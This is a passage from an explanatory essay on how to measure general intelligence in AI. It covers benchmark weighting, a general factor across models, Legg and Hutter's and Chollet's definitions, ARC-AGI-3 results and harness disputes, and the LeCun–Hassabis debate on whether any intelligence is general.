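The choice of weights affects the score even with the arithmetic mean. GPT-5 earned 29 of its 57 points from knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, the abilities that text-based training helps most. Merging these three into one "academic" ability and weighting the resulting eight equally would lower the total to 47. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives half the weight to sensorimotor ability and half to the average of four cognitive abilities, so a flawless chatbot without a body would score 50 percent. Chen and colleagues do not consider speed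 part of general intelligence, and leaving it out would raise GPT-5's score to 60.

These changes are large enough to matter when debating whether a system is halfway to AGI, but the finding that GPT-5 remembered nothing between sessions does not depend on the weights.

### Do the abilities rise together?

A single score makes more sense if abilities are correlated. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who did well on one test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed unrelated, and he proposed the general factor *g* to explain this.

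To look for such a factor, a statistician can take many people's scores and find the weighted sum of the tests that captures the most variation between people. This sum is called the first principal component. If every pair of *k* tests has correlation *r*, it captures a share of (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* of this variation. For five tests, that is 20 percent when the scores are uncorrelated, 60 percent when *r* is 0.5 and 92 percent when *r* is 0.9. In human data, the share is typically 40 to 60 percent.

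Psychologists agree much more about the pattern than about its cause. Spearman thought *g* might be a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson replied that no single capacity was needed to explain the pattern, because if every test draws on many small, separate processes, any two tests will share some of them and their scores will correlate.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looked for the same pattern in AI by treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. His table covers 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but 58 percent of the cells are empty because developers stop reporting scores on old benchmarks as new ones appear. Only 19 models have scores on all five of his core benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.

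Among those 19 models, the first component accounts for 90 percent of the variation in scores. When Krakauer shuffled the scores at random, the component's share exceeded about 41 percent only one time in twenty, so the small sample does not explain the pattern. Some of the pattern arises because newer models tend to be better at everything, but after he removed a steady trend over time, the first component still accounted for 77 percent.

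He then compared models released close together. The share was 92 percent for those from March 2023 to March 2024, when most developers were building larger versions of similar models. It fell to 77 percent for those from April to September 2024. Krakauer interprets this as the start of specialization, as some developers turned to tools and others to longer reasoning. On a smaller set of four benchmarks, the share for the later models was 64 percent.

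Krakauer has better evidence for the rise in his title than for the fall. Each of the two periods has only seven models with complete scores, and the later period on the smaller set has four, too few for a significance test. Krakauer did find a statistically significant change in early 2024, but he cautions that the test compares overlapping groups of models and may not distinguish a trend from a structural break. The fall may also have occurred because models were approaching the maximum score on some benchmarks. When nearly all models answer nearly every question correctly, the remaining differences between their scores are small and correlate less, even if no developer has specialized.

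Krakauer also reports that when the general factor (the first component) is removed, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks are negative, which he takes as a sign that models gain in one area at the expense of another. Much of this pattern follows from removing the component. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to it, so each model's leftover scores must add up to roughly zero, and that alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25, close to Krakauer's −0.24. Which pairs remain positive may still be informative. Competition mathematics correlates positively with graduate science, and arithmetic with programming.

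These results partly answer Mitchell's complaint about giving human exams to machines, because among LLMs, as among people, a good score on one academic benchmark is evidence of good scores on others. But the reasons are probably different. Models vary enormously in size and training and learn from overlapping collections of text, so a shared factor might mainly reflect how much a developer spent. In an earlier analysis, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a dominant factor across 591 models and, according to Krakauer, concluded that it measured achievement rather than intelligence.

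A general factor also describes differences within a group of models, so no single model can have one. The factor would appear even if every model were poor at everything, as long as some were consistently better than others. The method also misses any weakness that all the models share. If every model scores zero on long-term memory, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did, those scores cannot correlate with anything, so the analysis leaves out the most prominent weakness in Hendrycks and colleagues' profile.

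### Generality without intelligence

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that researchers should stop asking whether models are intelligent and measure only how generally they perform. They keep one assumption that they say tests of machine intelligence usually make, that a system should handle many tasks. They drop two others, that some fixed set of tasks can represent ability and that an inner trait called intelligence explains success.

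Part of their evidence is that models rank differently on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and on LMArena, where users vote for the answer they prefer. This seems to conflict with the strong correlations Krakauer found, but he mostly compared academic tests with one another. Even in his data, programming scores barely correlate with scores on a harder test of general knowledge. Whether abilities rise together depends on which ones the researcher includes.

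Dhar and colleagues define generality as expected performance over a distribution of tasks, as *The Relativity of AGI* does. This definition doesn't require a theory of intelligence, but someone still has to choose the tasks. Dhar and colleagues ask for a "diverse and representative" sample, but Hendrycks and colleagues could describe their ten abilities that way, and OpenAI could describe its 44 occupations that way too.

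They also show that an average is not enough, because a system that fails only the hardest tasks can have the same mean as one that fails only trivial tasks. They therefore plot success against difficulty and measure the spread of the curve, using a formula from earlier work by José Hernández-Orallo and others. The narrower the spread, the more general the system. A system that solves every task up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it scores well, and users would find it easy to predict.

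The formula can give a better system a lower generality score. A system that solves every task up to difficulty *H* has a spread proportional to *H*^1.5, so one that solves every task up to 2*H* gets just over a third of the score. The measure makes sense only alongside a separate figure for how difficult a task the system can manage, so Dhar and colleagues, like Morris and colleagues, need one number for breadth and another for depth.

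### Choosing a system by its profile

For a pragmatist, the separate scores are much more useful than the total because a user can weight them to suit the job. A tenant with a question about a lease needs a model that reads well and does not make up laws. GPT-5 got full marks for reading but none for avoiding made-up claims. A programmer with automatic tests can tolerate that weakness more easily. GPT-5's failure at rhythm matters little to either of them.

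Penalizing unevenness can reverse a buyer's ranking of two systems. A company could give five kinds of work to the system that is perfect at five abilities and keep its staff for the rest. It might have no use for the system that is half good at everything, because someone would have to check its work on every job. The geometric mean ranks the second system higher. It is a sensible measure of whether one machine could take over all of a person's mental work, which usually draws on several abilities at once, but few buyers are looking for such a machine.

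Broad testing gives some protection against surprises. Dhar and colleagues cite results from learning theory to argue that the margin of error for predicting performance on new tasks shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks tested, so testing on 100 tasks gives a margin about one-tenth as wide as testing on one. This holds only if the new tasks come from the same source as the old ones, so a company cannot rely on it if its work looks nothing like a psychologist's test battery.

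Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation. It does not measure price, how long a system can work before it goes wrong, or whether it would succeed again on a second attempt. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics, yet on some of METR's longer tasks it succeeded on one attempt and failed on another.

A profile also records what a system can do when it is tested, but an employer may care more about what it could learn in its first month on the job. Hendrycks and colleagues give 10 points to storing new information and 1 point to working out a rule from feedback. François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so he would mainly test learning.

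## Generality as the ability to learn new things

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, concluded that intelligence is the ability to learn and adapt quickly. They considered whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, since the child learns faster but the adult can do more and makes fewer mistakes, and thought the answer depended on how much time the child gets. Someone who solves a hard problem at once is drawing on experience, while someone who solves it only after trying a vast number of answers may need hardly any intelligence. On a definition like this, a list of tasks that a system has mastered is weak evidence of intelligence, because its developers may have trained it on each of them.

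### A sum over every environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a single measure of intelligence that would apply equally to a person, a monkey and a program. In their framework, an agent interacts with an environment in turns. On each turn, the agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Nobody tells the agent the rules, so it has to infer them from what happens.

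In one example, an agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. If the coins are fair, the best guess is one head, which is right half the time. If each coin instead lands heads 90 percent of the time, an agent that keeps guessing one head is right only 18 percent of the time, but one that notices the bias and switches to two is right 81 percent of the time.

Their measure adds up the agent's results over all environments:

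Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment and Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight.

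Suppose there are only two environments. A 3-bit program describes the first, where the agent earns reward by choosing 1 instead of 0. A 13-bit program describes the second, a more complicated game. (Real programs would be longer, but only the difference in length affects the comparison.) The weights are 1/8 and 1/8192. Agent A gets 90 percent of the reward in the simple environment and none in the complicated one, so it scores 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.1125. Agent B gets 80 percent in the simple one and plays the complicated game perfectly, so it scores 0.1 + 0.0001 = 0.1001. A scores higher even though it cannot play the second game.

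Complicated environments far outnumber simple ones, so together they carry more weight than this example suggests. But any single job an employer would pay for, such as drafting leases under a particular country's law, takes a very long program to describe, so it hardly affects the total.

Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this justification. The principle does seem out of place here, because even if it is good advice for an agent choosing between theories of its environment, that does not make success in simple environments more important.

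Nobody can compute the measure, because no program can work out K for every input. If one could, someone could write a short program that goes through all environments until it finds one with K above a million bits, then prints its description. That program would itself describe the environment in far fewer than a million bits, contradicting the value of K it had found. In practice, researchers can find a short program for an environment but can't generally prove that no shorter one exists. K also depends on the programming language, so two people using different languages could rank the same agents differently.

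Researchers therefore cannot use the measure to determine whether GPT-6 Astra is generally intelligent, and it has no threshold for AGI in any case. Its main contribution is the requirement that an agent succeed in environments it has not been told about.

### What the learner started with

Chollet's definition, from the 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, also charges a system for what it already knew. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, summarize it as the ability to acquire new skills efficiently and solve novel problems that the system's makers did not prepare it for. Leaving out some weights, the 2019 formula is roughly

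intelligence = average over tasks of (skill reached × difficulty of generalization) / (prior knowledge + experience)

Difficulty of generalization is how far the task differs from anything the system practiced on. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at an equally unfamiliar card game. The first started with 1 unit of relevant knowledge and needed 9 units of practice, while the second started with 4 and needed 1. The second learned nine times as efficiently if we count only practice, but only twice as efficiently if we include prior knowledge, because it used 5 units in total and the first used 10. Chollet defines these quantities by the lengths of programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly, but a test designer can try to hold prior knowledge and practice constant and compare the resulting skill.

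Pei Wang defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system has finite memory and computing power, has to respond in real time, and must accept problems that nobody anticipated. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) puts no limit on an agent's computing power and relates its measure to AIXI, a theoretical agent that is provably optimal but could never run on a real computer. AIXI would get the highest possible score on this measure, but Wang's definition excludes it because it does not work with insufficient resources.

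Wang's definition describes how a system works but doesn't include a way to score it. It also treats adaptation as continuous, whereas most AI developers still train a model at length and then deploy it with fixed parameters.

### Puzzles without instructions

Chollet created a set of visual puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to test for intelligence as he defined it. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, usually about three, in which a rule turns the first grid into the second. The test taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorizing old puzzles should not help. The only prior knowledge the puzzles require is what children have by about age four, such as that objects persist and that shapes have an inside and an outside.

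OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0 percent on the ARC-AGI tests in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5 percent in 2024. That December, OpenAI's o3 reached 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computation, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. ARC Prize is the foundation that Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up to run the tests. It released ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format, in March 2025.

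ARC-AGI-3, which followed in March 2026, consists of 135 small games. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the design. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors and can press a few keys or select a cell. The player gets no explanation of what the keys do, what the shapes are or how to win. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine the rules the player has discovered. In one maze game, the player has to learn to move around, then to fight guards, and then to avoid patrols. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols, and the games wait for each move, so quick reflexes don't help.

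To set a human standard, ARC Prize paid 486 members of the public to play candidate games at a test center in San Francisco. They got no instructions and only one attempt at each game. About ten people tried each game, and it could enter the test only if at least two finished it.

An AI system's score depends on how many actions it takes. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the rule for each level:

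level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

The human figure is the median among the people who completed the level. A system that needs twice as many actions gets 25 percent, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 percent. Bonuses for beating the human figure are small and capped. Later levels count for more, and reasoning between moves is not penalized.

ARC Prize has often said that people can solve 100 percent of the games. This means that some people can solve each game, not that a typical person can solve them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. All ten players who tried one game finished it, but only two of fourteen finished another. Across all 25 games, players succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3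 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48 percent on these games.

Comparing people at 100 percent with AI below 1 percent made the gap look about twice as wide as it was for an average tester. The forum user momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, calls this contrast "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose their measure to get a striking result. That charge is too strong, since ARC Prize published its rules and the players' records, and models were much worse than people in March.

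### From under 1 percent to 99.9

At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. The Decoder reported in *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 still scored below 1 percent when ARC Prize analyzed 160 of their games. Scores then rose very quickly.

| Results from 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's memory features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
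| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | — |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | — |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | — |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | — |

The December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and the September ones from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

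Astra's two scores come from the same model and the same games. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features for long tasks, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and replace older parts of the conversation with a summary when it gets too long (OpenAI calls this compaction).

OpenAI had complained in July that ARC Prize's harness severely limited GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had access to its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

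The effect on Astra was even larger. Developers can set how much a model reasons before each reply. Astra scored 62.7 percent in the Standard harness at the maximum setting, but 96.7 percent in the Provider Adapter with reasoning set to "none". Doing well in these games probably depends on building up an understanding over dozens of moves. If the model keeps what it has worked out, the next move is often obvious. In the Standard harness, it has to reconstruct much of that understanding from its notes every turn, and more reasoning only partly makes up for the loss.

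This explanation is incomplete. With reasoning set to "none", there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so compaction and the fuller record of the game may account for most of the gain at that setting. ARC Prize's results do not separate the two features. Oddly, Astra scored higher in the Standard harness with no reasoning (35.2 percent) than with a little (17.5 percent). Perhaps it wrote more of its working in the visible notes, which were kept, but that is a guess.

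Astra also learned the games in fewer moves than people did. In the Provider Adapter at maximum reasoning, it beat the human median on 96 percent of levels and used about 52 percent fewer actions per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person or better. ARC Prize had expected AI to need much more trial and error than people even after it could finish the games. Astra's notes, which used a compact shorthand it had invented for objects, coordinates and planned sequences of moves, also suggest that it had found the rules and was not just trying things.

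The comparison counts only actions, so Astra could think through many possible moves before making one without penalty. Its 99.9 percent run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the human testers cost about $13 per attempt before bonuses. Chollet's definition does not penalize a system for expensive computation, but the expense matters more under Wang's requirement that a system cope with limited resources.

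### Whose memory is it?

ARC Prize originally wanted no added software, known as a harness, in its official results because of an experiment in which researchers built harnesses around three public games and then tried them on others. A harness from a team at Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on one game, but on another the model scored 0 percent with or without the harness. The designers had evidently built some of their own understanding of the games into the software, and that understanding did not carry over.

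Other teams have since had more general success. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30 to 100 percent with its agent system. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. This is a sensible way to study any unfamiliar system, but the researchers chose it for these games, and the public games were available to everyone while the team was working.

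After OpenAI's complaint, Chollet decided which software to allow based on what it was made for. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the test but accepted general settings that any customer can use, if the tester reports them and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that an assembled system scored 99.9 percent, whereas "the thing on sale is a model". It adds that news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although Sol had played in the Standard harness. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent. But The Next Web is wrong about what is on sale. OpenAI says it uses retained reasoning and compaction in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding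 agent, so most of its customers buy the model together with these memory features.

The higher score is therefore the better guide to deployed products, while the lower one is better for comparing models from different companies. The higher score is also the fairer comparison with people, since the human players could remember their thoughts from earlier moves. If the ability to learn depends on memory, as it does in humans, it makes little sense to leave memory out of the system. But if the system includes software that supplies the answers, or a strategy that works only in these games, the test partly measures the ingenuity of the people who wrote it.

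### Replacing a test once AI passes it

ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone and a step change in what leading models can do, but said it was not claiming Astra was AGI. The games are small, their rules never change at random, and each has a fixed way to win, so they are not as open-ended as the real world. Knoop said "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". When ARC Prize launched the games, it had also said that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

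ARC Prize had been less cautious about what failure would prove. Before the launch, it wrote that as long as there was a wide gap between people and AI, "we do not have AGI". The two positions are consistent, because passing can be necessary for AGI without being sufficient, but they leave open what would be sufficient.

Chollet answered in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI. Applying this standard means replacing each test that AI passes, and he announced the standard well before Astra passed. There is also a practical reason to replace a test: developers can have a model generate thousands of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results. Chollet and colleagues found a sign that this or something like it had happened. When they tested Google's Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2,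 the puzzles contained only numbers and the instructions did not mention ARC, but the model's reasoning correctly named the color ARC uses for each number.

Designers of these tests look for tasks that current models fail, so every new test begins with a low score, however close AI may have come to people overall. A low score on a new test therefore shows that some gap remains, but not how wide it is. Nor can anyone establish that such tasks are impossible to create, because people can only keep trying and failing to create them. A single strange puzzle that AI cannot do would be enough to delay declaring that AGI has arrived.

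The time each test lasted is more informative. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, until o3. ARC-AGI-2 lasted less than two. In December 2026 a competitor, Yi-Chia Chen, won its grand prize with 91.25 percent in an offline test, as EconoTimes reported in *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). ARC-AGI-3 lasted about six months if OpenAI's memory features are allowed. Designers seem to be finding it harder to make tests that last, though three tests are too few to establish a trend.

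Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will test the "invention gap", or tasks that require new ideas. The test will follow Chollet's rule if ordinary people can do these tasks easily, but if only exceptional people can, AI will have to meet a standard that most humans can't, and the complaint about moving goalposts will be justified. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a LessWrong post, already puts the typical human score on ARC-AGI-2 at about 50 percent.

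AI systems may soon be capable of invention too. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues wrote that machines able to adapt efficiently enough for paradigm-shifting innovation "remain firmly within the realm of science fiction". By December, ARC Prize had cited AI proofs concerning the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis as work that used the same abilities as its games. These proofs are not necessarily paradigm-shifting, but few people would have called them routine.

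### How much data it took

Astra learned each game quickly, but only after training on an enormous amount of text. Critics who define intelligence as learning efficiency consider this the most important issue. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). A 13-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, less than a hundred-thousandth as much language, but still learns some things better than the models do.

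One reply is that evolution did most of the child's training in advance. It surely did some, but the human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 750 megabytes at 2 bits each, compared with tens of terabytes for Llama's text. Evolution cannot have passed on a comparable store of facts, though it could have passed on a better way of learning, which is what the critics say LLMs lack. Another reply is that counting words leaves out years of sights, sounds and touch. Including them narrows the gap, but children who are blind from birth also learn to speak and reason well.

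Some researchers have tried to solve ARC puzzles without training on large amounts of text. Chollet and colleagues describe CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 parameters that trains from scratch on each puzzle alone and solves 20 percent of ARC-AGI-1. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small model from scratch on about a thousand puzzles in an hour and a half. In the 2026 competition, a model with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, scored 35.69 percent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. These results show that machines can learn abstract rules from little data. But these models can do only these puzzles, so they lack the generality that LLMs get from training on vast amounts of text.

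A customer pays for what the system can learn from now on and need not care how much its developer spent on training. Chollet's measure of intelligence, however, divides by prior knowledge, so a system that learns a game quickly because it has seen thousands of similar ones deserves less credit. ARC Prize tried to limit this advantage by making the private games deliberately different from the public ones, but it could not rule out that developers trained on games of their own. Astra's results are therefore strong evidence that it can learn unfamiliar games, but weaker evidence that it learns efficiently in Chollet's full sense.

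### Learning on the job

A deployed agent mostly has to keep what it learns in its conversation and in saved files. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) shows how much an agent can learn using files. Frieder's agents tested ideas about a game's rules in short bursts of moves. They saved the rules they had confirmed, the ideas they had ruled out and any scripts worth reusing, so they could read them after the original conversation no longer fit in the model's memory. They scored 75.56 percent on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard using an open-weight model on a single graphics processor, without internet access or any training on the test games.

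Astra did something similar when ARC Prize let it run code. For the maze game, it wrote a program to find paths, then one for combat and one for the patrols. It also wrote a tool to check its predictions against what happened. Saved programs do more than keep a record, since they let the agent do things it could not do before.

Hendrycks and colleagues would probably see this as another way of disguising the lack of long-term memory. Over longer periods they would be partly right, because an agent has to find and reread the right notes each time, from a collection that keeps growing. A person who practices a skill eventually stops needing notes. Notes also work best for knowledge that someone can put into words or code, so they leave out much of what an experienced employee knows about a workplace. But a company can inspect an agent's notes, correct them and give them to a thousand other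 agents, which it cannot do with an employee's experience.

A model's parameters can also change during use. The winning teams in ARC Prize's 2024 and 2025 competitions briefly retrained their models on each new puzzle before answering it. Doing this continuously in a product is harder, because new training can damage old abilities and the company's earlier safety tests might not apply to the changed model. Developers instead release a new model every few months. The new model may well know what the old one didn't, but the company decided what to teach it, so this is poor evidence that the deployed system can learn.

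By Wang's definition, an agent with a good set of files adapts, within limits, to problems that nobody prepared it for. It is much less clear how long it can keep adapting. ARC Prize designed its games to take a person about 20 minutes at most, so even a perfect score is little evidence of whether an agent would be better at a job after a month than on its first day.

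## The argument that human level is the wrong yardstick

ARC Prize scored Astra's play against the median person who finished each level. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks it is a mistake to treat people as the model of a general learner. In a podcast interview quoted in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said there is "no such thing as general intelligence". In his view, the term just means human-level intelligence, and human intelligence is highly specialized. He also co-wrote *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which proposes that researchers give up AGI as a goal and judge systems by how fast they learn useful tasks, including tasks that no person can do.

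### Are people general?

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that two reasons for calling people general count only the tasks that matter to humans. The first is that an ordinary adult can do many kinds of things, and the second is that a person can train for almost any occupation, from plumbing to medicine. Evolution made people good at what kept their ancestors alive, so they cross a cluttered room easily but find chess hard, although chess is much easier to program. Even Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best player in history, loses to programs that are not especially difficult to write. LeCun says people lose because they lack the memory to search through enough sequences of moves.

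Chess is a weak example of a task outside the human range, because people can learn the game and the example concerns only how well they play it. Echolocation, which Goldfeder and colleagues also mention, comes closer, but some blind people have learned a crude form of it by clicking their tongues and listening for echoes.

In a 2019 interview excerpted in AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*, LeCun made a more ambitious argument by counting all the tasks that a mind could conceivably face. One example is a function that takes in a string of bits and returns yes or no. Two bits allow four inputs (00, 01, 10 and 11), and each can get either answer, so there are 2^4 = 16 such functions. In general, *n* bits allow 2^*n* inputs and therefore 2^(2^*n*) functions, which for ten bits is 2^1024. But only 2^100 different systems can be fully described in 100 bits, so systems of that size can compute at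 most one in 2^924 of the ten-bit functions, or about one in 10^278.

LeCun applied this to the million or so nerve fibers that leave each eye. If each fiber is either on or off, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort the possible patterns into two classes, and the brain's visual system can compute only a tiny share of them. (In the interview he gave the figure as 2^1,000,000, which is the number of patterns.)

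The same is true of machines. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters contains 1.6 × 10^13 bits, so it has at most 2^(1.6 × 10^13) possible settings. But there are 2^(1.1 × 10^15) yes-or-no functions of a 50-bit input, which is about the length of a six-letter word. The argument therefore shows that no finite system is general across all functions, but not that people are more specialized than anything else.

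It also gives equal weight to functions that nobody would want to compute. Almost all ten-bit functions are like the results of 1,024 coin tosses, and you can't describe one in a way that is much shorter than listing every result. A person could write that list on paper and look up the answers, but would have no reason to.

LeCun replies that people consider themselves general because they can't imagine the tasks that are beyond them. He gives the example of a gas, which physicists describe by its pressure and temperature while ignoring the position and speed of each molecule. The molecules' movements might contain a strong pattern that humans are not able to perceive. Such a pattern is possible, but people do not rely on perception alone. They worked out that gases consist of molecules and now simulate their motion on computers.

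LeCun also imagines a surgeon who randomly rearranges the fibers of an infant's optic nerve. The child would never learn to see normally, he says, because neurons in the visual cortex connect mainly to their neighbors and so need signals from adjacent points in a scene to arrive close together. That is good evidence that the visual cortex is specialized. However, an engineer could largely undo the damage with a program that recorded which fibers tended to fire together, since neighboring points in a scene usually look alike.

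### General or universal?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X in December 2025 that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Universal intelligence, in Legg and Hutter's sense, means doing well across every computable environment. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree in what it learns. But he argued that a general architecture can in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and that brains and large AI models are both approximately such systems. He also drew the opposite lesson from the chess example. According to The Decoder, he found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, along with science and the 747.

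Goldfeder and colleagues answer that even if brains could compute anything in principle, people have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Hassabis's theoretical standard is too easy to meet. A home computer from the 1980s could also run any program if it had unlimited time and memory, and few people would call it generally intelligent. Running a program is also much easier than working out from examples which program is needed. To learn a ten-bit function with no pattern, any learner would have to see all 1,024 cases. LeCun's standard, however, is impossible to meet. The invention of chess is better evidence of generality than either standard, because it shows what people have managed with limited brains and short lives.

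Hassabis was defending the concept of AGI, not claiming that anyone had built it. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January 2026 he described current systems as "nowhere near" AGI.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that the no-free-lunch theorem, the same result behind Hassabis's concession about specialization, makes a truly general learner impossible. David Wolpert proved a version of it for machine learning in 1996. Suppose a learner has seen that the correct answer is yes for the inputs 00, 01 and 10, and must guess the answer for 11. Two of the 16 possible functions fit those answers, and one gives yes for 11 while the other gives no. If all functions are equally likely, either guess is right half the time. The same reasoning applies to longer inputs and any learning method, so every learner averages 50 percent on unseen cases.

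The no free lunch theorem assumes that all functions are equally likely. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that this assumption makes the training data worthless as evidence about new cases. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption absurd for any real situation.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measured how far real data depart from randomness by using compressibility, or how short a program can reproduce the data. Fewer than about one in 500,000 random strings of bits can be shortened by 20 bits or more, whereas most of the real datasets they tried could be compressed substantially. They also turned tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images and gave them to networks designed for computer vision. The networks learned to make good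 predictions, although the tables had no spatial layout. Even untrained language models with random parameters assigned higher probability to simple sequences of numbers than to complicated ones.

The Poggio Lab at MIT proposes that the world is learnable because complicated functions in it are made of simpler ones that each depend on a few inputs. For example, nine two-input functions can combine ten bits into a one-bit answer. There are 16 choices for each, so a fixed arrangement of nine allows at most 16^9 = 2^36 functions, or about 69 billion, far fewer than the 2^1024 possible functions from ten bits to one.

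A learner therefore has to assume something about its tasks, but one set of assumptions may suit many tasks. Goldblum and colleagues note that engineers once designed separate systems for vision, language and other kinds of data, but now use one type of network, the transformer, for all of them. The theorem does not support the idea that each task needs its own kind of learner.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

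Goldfeder and colleagues define superhuman adaptable intelligence as the ability to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. This is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence, but they object to his use of the word "general" and to his view that researchers should measure progress against people. LeCun gives a similar reason for denying that LLMs are intelligent. He is quoted in The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* paraphrasing the psychologist Jean Piaget's idea that intelligence is what you do when you don't know. Astra's success at games whose rules nobody had explained to it counts against applying LeCun's conclusion to current models.

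They expect the best systems to be specialists, because a system with limited computing power does better at one task if it doesn't have to divide that power among others. Their main example is AlphaFold, which DeepMind designed for a single task. Training on several tasks at once can also make a model worse at some of them, though they acknowledge that it can help when the tasks have something in common. But a large model can contain specialized parts and send each request to the right one, and it would still be general in the sense that matters to its users.

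Goldfeder and colleagues say that a good definition of the goal must be feasible, consistent and measurable, and they find fault with every definition of AGI they consider. They reject OpenAI's wording twice in the same table, once as inconsistent (where they attribute it to Morris and colleagues) and once as impossible to assess. Much of the charge of inconsistency comes from taking "general" to mean "unlimited", but people don't usually use the word that way. For example, nobody expects a general store to stock everything.

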